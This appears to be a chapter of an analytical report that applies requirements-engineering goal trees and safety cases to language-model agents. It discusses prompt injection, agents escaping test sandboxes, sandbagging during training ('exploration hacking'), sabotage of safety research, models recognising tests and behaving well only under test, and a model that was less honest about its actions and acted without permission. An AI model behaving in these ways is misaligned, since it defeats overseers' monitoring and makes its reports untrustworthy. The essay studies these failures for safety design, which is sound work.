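A prompt is the text of instructions that developers give the model. Nothing forces the model to follow it, even though it looks like a specification. The instruction "Ask before you delete anything" makes the model more likely to ask, but it doesn't disable the delete command. Instructions also reach the model through the same channel as data, so the model may follow a sentence worded as an order in a web page or a customer's email. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

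Users can ask an agent for almost anything, so engineers can't limit its operational design domain as they would for a car that drives only on dry streets. Long tasks add more untested situations. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

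### Adapting goal methods to prompts and tools

Yu and Zhao (2026) argue in *4D-ARE* that goal methods must be adapted for language-model agents. They say these methods assume components that behave consistently, treat obstacles as exceptions instead of starting from what the agent must not do, and produce specifications for code instead of prompts.

The objection about prompts is the strongest. A programmer can check code against a leaf goal, but a prompt that repeats the leaf goal word for word gives no assurance that the model will meet it. KAOS already covers the other two objections. It has always assigned expectations to people, who don't behave consistently either, and it treats a rule about what an agent must not do as an Avoid goal.

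Yu and Zhao tried their method on an agent that explains to a bank's managers why sales targets were missed. Interviews produced 12 questions in four groups: results, staff activity, resources and the wider market. The team recorded which questions help to explain which others, where the data are, when the agent may give advice and what it must never say. They turned this into a prompt of about 200 lines.

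On 20 test questions, the number of prohibited statements, such as recommendations about personnel, fell from an average of 2.1 per answer to 0.1. The number of groups covered rose from 1.2 to 3.8. Yu and Zhao call the results preliminary because they wrote the questions to demonstrate the method and had only one person count. The rise in coverage mostly shows that the model followed the prompt's instruction to cover all four groups, and it doesn't show that the explanations were right. The prompt links low sales to infrequent customer visits, so the agent may give that explanation even when the real cause is different.

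An average of 0.1 prohibited statements per answer still means two in 20 answers. A manager who reads the answers can ignore those statements, but a similar failure rate would be unacceptable for an agent that deletes files. Yu and Zhao say the method does not cover agents that act without a human decision.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) covers agents that act. It uses i*, a notation that a different Yu introduced in 1993, to model the user, the agent, the operator and the suppliers of the model and tools as actors who depend on one another. Yu (2026) then looks for tasks that serve a functional goal and also help or hurt a soft goal. One such task, calling the language model, affects four soft goals: security, cost, reliability and the operator's ability to see what the agent is doing.

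Yu recommends writing the code for each such concern once and running it around every task that needs it. The paper offers 12 patterns for this, four of them specific to agents. These four limit the files, commands and websites that tools may use, screen for prompt injection, cap spending on model calls, and record every action.

To test the approach, Yu examined the source code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 files. The code contained three different versions of the check that keeps tools inside permitted folders. The leaf goal "no tool touches a file outside the permitted folders" holds only if every tool has a correct check, and fixing one version may leave the same fault in the others.

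Yu's file counts are rough because they come from keyword searches. In a sample of files that seemed to contain folder checks, only 32% did, which reduces the estimate from 68 files to about 22. Yu didn't measure the agent's behaviour, so the study shows how scattered the checks are but not how often an agent gets past them.

### A server agent that must not lose data

Suppose the server agent has the goal Avoid[UnrecoverableDataLoss]. Its model can run commands on the servers and reads logs and customers' support tickets. The tree could look like this:

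- **Avoid[UnrecoverableDataLoss]**: no record that the company still needs is ever missing from both the servers and the backups. AND-refined into:
  - The backup service copies every new or changed record to separate storage within an hour. *Expectation* on the backup service.
  - The storage refuses to change or delete a copy unless a person approves it from an account that the agent can't use. *Expectation* on the storage's access rights.
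  - The person approves a deletion only if the company no longer needs the record. *Expectation* on the approving person.
  - The agent doesn't delete or damage a record before the backup service has copied it. *Requirement* on the model.

The satisfaction argument has two cases. A record that the backup service hasn't copied yet is still on the servers, because the agent leaves it alone. Once a copy exists, it stays until a person approves its deletion, which happens only if nobody needs the record. The argument also relies on these assumptions:

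1. The agent has no other way into the storage, such as an administrator's password left in a file.
2. Staff can restore the copies.
3. Nothing else, such as a broken disk, destroys a record before the backup service copies it.
4. The storage always has room for the next copy.

The engineers can now ask which leaves the model could break.

| Leaf | Could the model break it? |
|---|---|
| The storage protects the copies | No, if assumption 1 is true |
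| The backup service copies records within an hour | Yes, for example by cutting the connection, but a separate machine can raise an alarm when a copy is late |
| The person approves only harmless deletions | Yes, if the person relies on the model's summary; less easily if the storage produces the list |
| The agent spares records without a copy | Yes |

The storage leaf is the only one that holds regardless of what the model does, but it still limits the damage considerably. If the person giving approval works from the storage's own list, the model can destroy new records from the last hour, or from however long staff take to respond to the alarm, but it can't destroy anything the backup service has already copied.

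The engineers can choose another refinement that reassigns the model's leaf to a small program they can check. For example, they could replace the agent's full command line with a tool that copies the affected records before it runs any command that changes them, though every such command would take longer and use more storage.

Negating the model's leaf goal helps find obstacles. The goal fails if the agent deletes a record that has no copy yet. This could happen if a customer's ticket contains text that reads like an order to clear today's sales, and the model follows it. A filter for prompt injection would make this less likely. The tool that copies records before deleting them would make the deleted records recoverable, even when the filter misses the text.

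There is also a conflict between two goals about the storage:

- Make room: □(StorageFull → ◊≤1h OldCopiesDeleted)
- Ask first: □(¬Approved → ¬OldCopiesDeleted)

Both goals protect data, since full storage can't take new copies. They conflict under the boundary condition ◊(StorageFull ∧ □≤1h ¬Approved), where the storage is full and no approval comes for an hour. This could happen if the storage fills up at night while the person who approves deletions is asleep. If the engineers don't resolve this conflict, an agent with permission to delete copies would choose for itself what to do, perhaps differently each time. It is better to warn people early. If the storage fills by 1% of its capacity a day, an alarm at 80% gives people 20 days to act.

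### When the test environment is not closed

Developers test risky behaviour in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed to the outside world. As with the storage, the safety argument is that any harm the agent does stays inside. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached real systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which showed that the assumption of a closed environment was false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a sign of growing risk, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

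Unlike the assumption that a road is dry, this one can fail because of what the agent does. An agent that tries many ways to finish a task may find one that gets it out of the sandbox. A more capable agent can try more ways, so a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. The record of the assumption should therefore require a review whenever the model changes. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to get out of the sandbox.

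### Scoring when an agent should stop

Some decisions can't be blocked in advance, so an agent needs a rule for when to stop and call a person. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen propose one, MS-RGR, in *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026). Their KAOS model divides the top goal into monitoring the user, keeping the user's trust and completing the task. The obstacles are a sensor that fails without warning and a user who has lost all trust. The strongest responses are to interrupt the task, switch to a fail-safe mode or hand over to a person.

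A risk score called DRI selects the response:

- P = 0.1 × e^(0.15*n*), where *n* is the number of recent prompts from the agent to the user.
- S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A, where L is the user's response time divided by the expected time, R the rate of refusals and A the rate of abandoned interactions.
- DRI = P × S ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1, where T is a measure of trust that starts at 1 and falls as risk accumulates.

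In one example, an elderly person takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a reminder instead of the expected 5, refuses 20% of reminders and abandons 10%, so S is 1.58. After five reminders, with T at 0.6, the score is 0.56. A sixth reminder raises the score above 0.6, and the agent then has to interrupt the task or switch to the fail-safe mode. If the score passes a higher threshold, a person is brought in.

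The score measures how badly the interaction is going, which may have little to do with how dangerous the next action is. The server agent could delete a database with its first command, before any user had ignored or refused anything.

Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each, with a 70% chance of user resistance at every step. When the sensor froze, MS-RGR had no silent failures, while a version that relied only on the sensor failed in 96% of runs. MS-RGR first intervened after an average of 4.1 steps, compared with 72 for the other version. But a method that relies only on a frozen sensor is bound to do badly, and the simulation generated the resistance that raises the score. Because all the data were synthetic, the result can't show that a high score coincides with real danger.

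They also applied the rule to recorded runs on AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks presented as ordinary tool use. They counted a task as refused if either the model or the rule stopped it. With the rule, refusals rose from 84.1% to 90.9% of 208 scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, an increase of 14 scenarios, and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other five models refused less than 7% of tasks, and the rule changed this by at most 0.6 percentage points. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the rule strengthens models that already refuse most harmful tasks but can't replace safety training.

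The test doesn't establish even that much. Since no user was waiting for a reminder, they replaced the response time L with a severity weight for the type of harm: 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for copyright. If R and A are zero and each tool call counts as a prompt, the score passes 0.6 on the second call for cybercrime, the fifth for fraud and the seventh for copyright, whatever those calls do. The rule then limits the number of steps in tasks already labelled as harmful. The test included no harmless tasks, so a rule that stopped every task would have scored 100%.

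The difference between the models may also come from the grading. According to the results table, the two models that improved were the only ones graded on their tool calls. The others received the tasks as plain chat messages, and a program searched their replies for phrases such as "I refuse", counting "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance. Chat replies also contain no tool calls, so there was little to score.

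The number of scenarios is unclear. The paper describes 44 behaviours in four variants each, which makes 176 scenarios. One of the reported refusal rates, 0.6%, matches 1 refusal in 176 scenarios, but no whole number of refusals out of 208 rounds to 0.6%.

### Safety cases as goal trees with evidence

A goal model for an agent shows what has to be true, and a safety case adds the evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases, but that the debate about using them for frontier AI is only beginning. When engineers turn a goal tree into a safety case, the top goal becomes the main claim, the refinement becomes the argument, and each leaf needs its own evidence. For the server agent, evidence for the storage leaf could come from a review of the access rights and from failed attempts to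 delete copies. Regular restore exercises would support the assumption that the copies are usable. Evidence for the model's leaf would have to come from test runs.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger it considers is sabotage, for example through false results. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

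Developers would train the model through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges the debate, and the judgement determines their rewards. An honest debater should win by exposing the flaws in a false answer, even if the judge could not have found them alone. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

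The safety case depends on four claims, one of which is that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. The model could make this claim false by never trying some arguments that would earn a high reward, since training can't reinforce arguments the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. One of their ideas is to keep one debater fixed and train the other against it for longer. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence that it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

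The next claim is that a model playing this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′. This concerns the rules of the game, so it doesn't depend on the model's motives. For it to hold, human judgements have to reward correct answers reliably enough, and the rules have to prevent obfuscated arguments from winning. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computing. Experiments so far give the claim limited support. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but the improvement has not carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

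The argument then has to show that the error rate stays below a limit, ε, once the model is in use. Developers would keep training the model on its actual work, so that it adapts as the questions change. This works only if the model keeps exploring, since it could hold back in later training too.

Finally, an error rate of ε must not lead to unacceptable outcomes. Buhl and colleagues look for a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do little damage. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do and *k* the number of decisions before the next round of training. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × *k* is small compared with everything at stake. If each command from the server agent could destroy at most one hour of new records, and developers retrained the agent after every 100 commands, ρ × *k* would be 100 hours of records.

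The damage from research is harder to limit. With ε at 1%, a model that completes 1,000 tasks may sabotage ten of them, and all ten could be safety tests of the company's next model. The claim also assumes that the offline data centre is secure, and an assumption of this kind failed in July 2026.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They suggest adding independent arguments, based for example on tests of behaviour or studies of the model's internal workings, so that the case could still hold if any one argument were flawed. As with two pedestrian detectors, developers would have to show that the arguments don't share a flaw.

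### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case can also cover the training itself, since a model can do harm before deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

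The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical proposals under alignment, containment and monitoring. As parts of a goal tree, they might look like this:

| Leaf | Proposed support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't teach the model to cheat | Clean up the training tasks; penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | Graders that recognise cheating |
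| The model can't get out | Attack the sandbox with models from the same training run, then close the gaps | Attackers that find the same gaps as the model in training |
| A monitor catches harmful actions in time | Live alerts that pause the run automatically | Signs of trouble in the model's actions or written reasoning |
| Investigators can find out what happened | Store records where nobody can alter them | Records of every relevant action |

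The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looks harmless, and the monitor would then have fewer signs of misbehavior to find.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that fully implementing the proposal would be a large improvement on current practice but isn't sure it would be enough. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, it relies heavily on sandboxing because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As models get broader access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. The argument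 for deployment therefore relies more on alignment, which is the part that depends most on the model.

### Claims about what the model is disposed to do

Some leaves are claims that the model can't do something, and others are claims that it won't. Buhl and colleagues define an alignment safety case as an argument that the system could take actions that lead to egregious harm but will not take them on its own. Claims that the model won't do something rest on its motives, meaning whatever makes it choose one available action over another. In their sketch, the claims about best play and about errors during use depend on motives. The server agent's leaf about sparing records that have no copy yet does too.

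Requirements theory has little to offer for modeling the goals of language-model agents. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, point out that its formulas cover the goals of the people who want a system, but not goals that the system itself has or forms while running. They expect existing methods to be enough for specifying limits on what a system can do, such as confinement or automatic shutdown, but think specifying its motives would be much harder. They call for a new theory that covers both kinds of goal but don't provide one.

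Without such a theory, developers mostly rely on tests, and a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in it as in real use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If it can't distinguish tests from real work, its rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If it instead recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about ten tests are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 30%. A model that recognises every test and misbehaves only in real use passes as often as a reliable one.

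Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with brakes. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. This helps, but recognition is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

Failed tests are much stronger evidence than passed ones. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest about its actions in those tests than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These results were a clearer reason to withhold the model than passing would have been to release it, since the value of a pass depends on how many of the tests the model recognised as tests.

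Containment tests can have the same weakness. When OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack a sandbox, a model that holds back makes the sandbox look stronger than it is. Human testers and a review of the sandbox's code would give evidence that doesn't depend on the model's effort.
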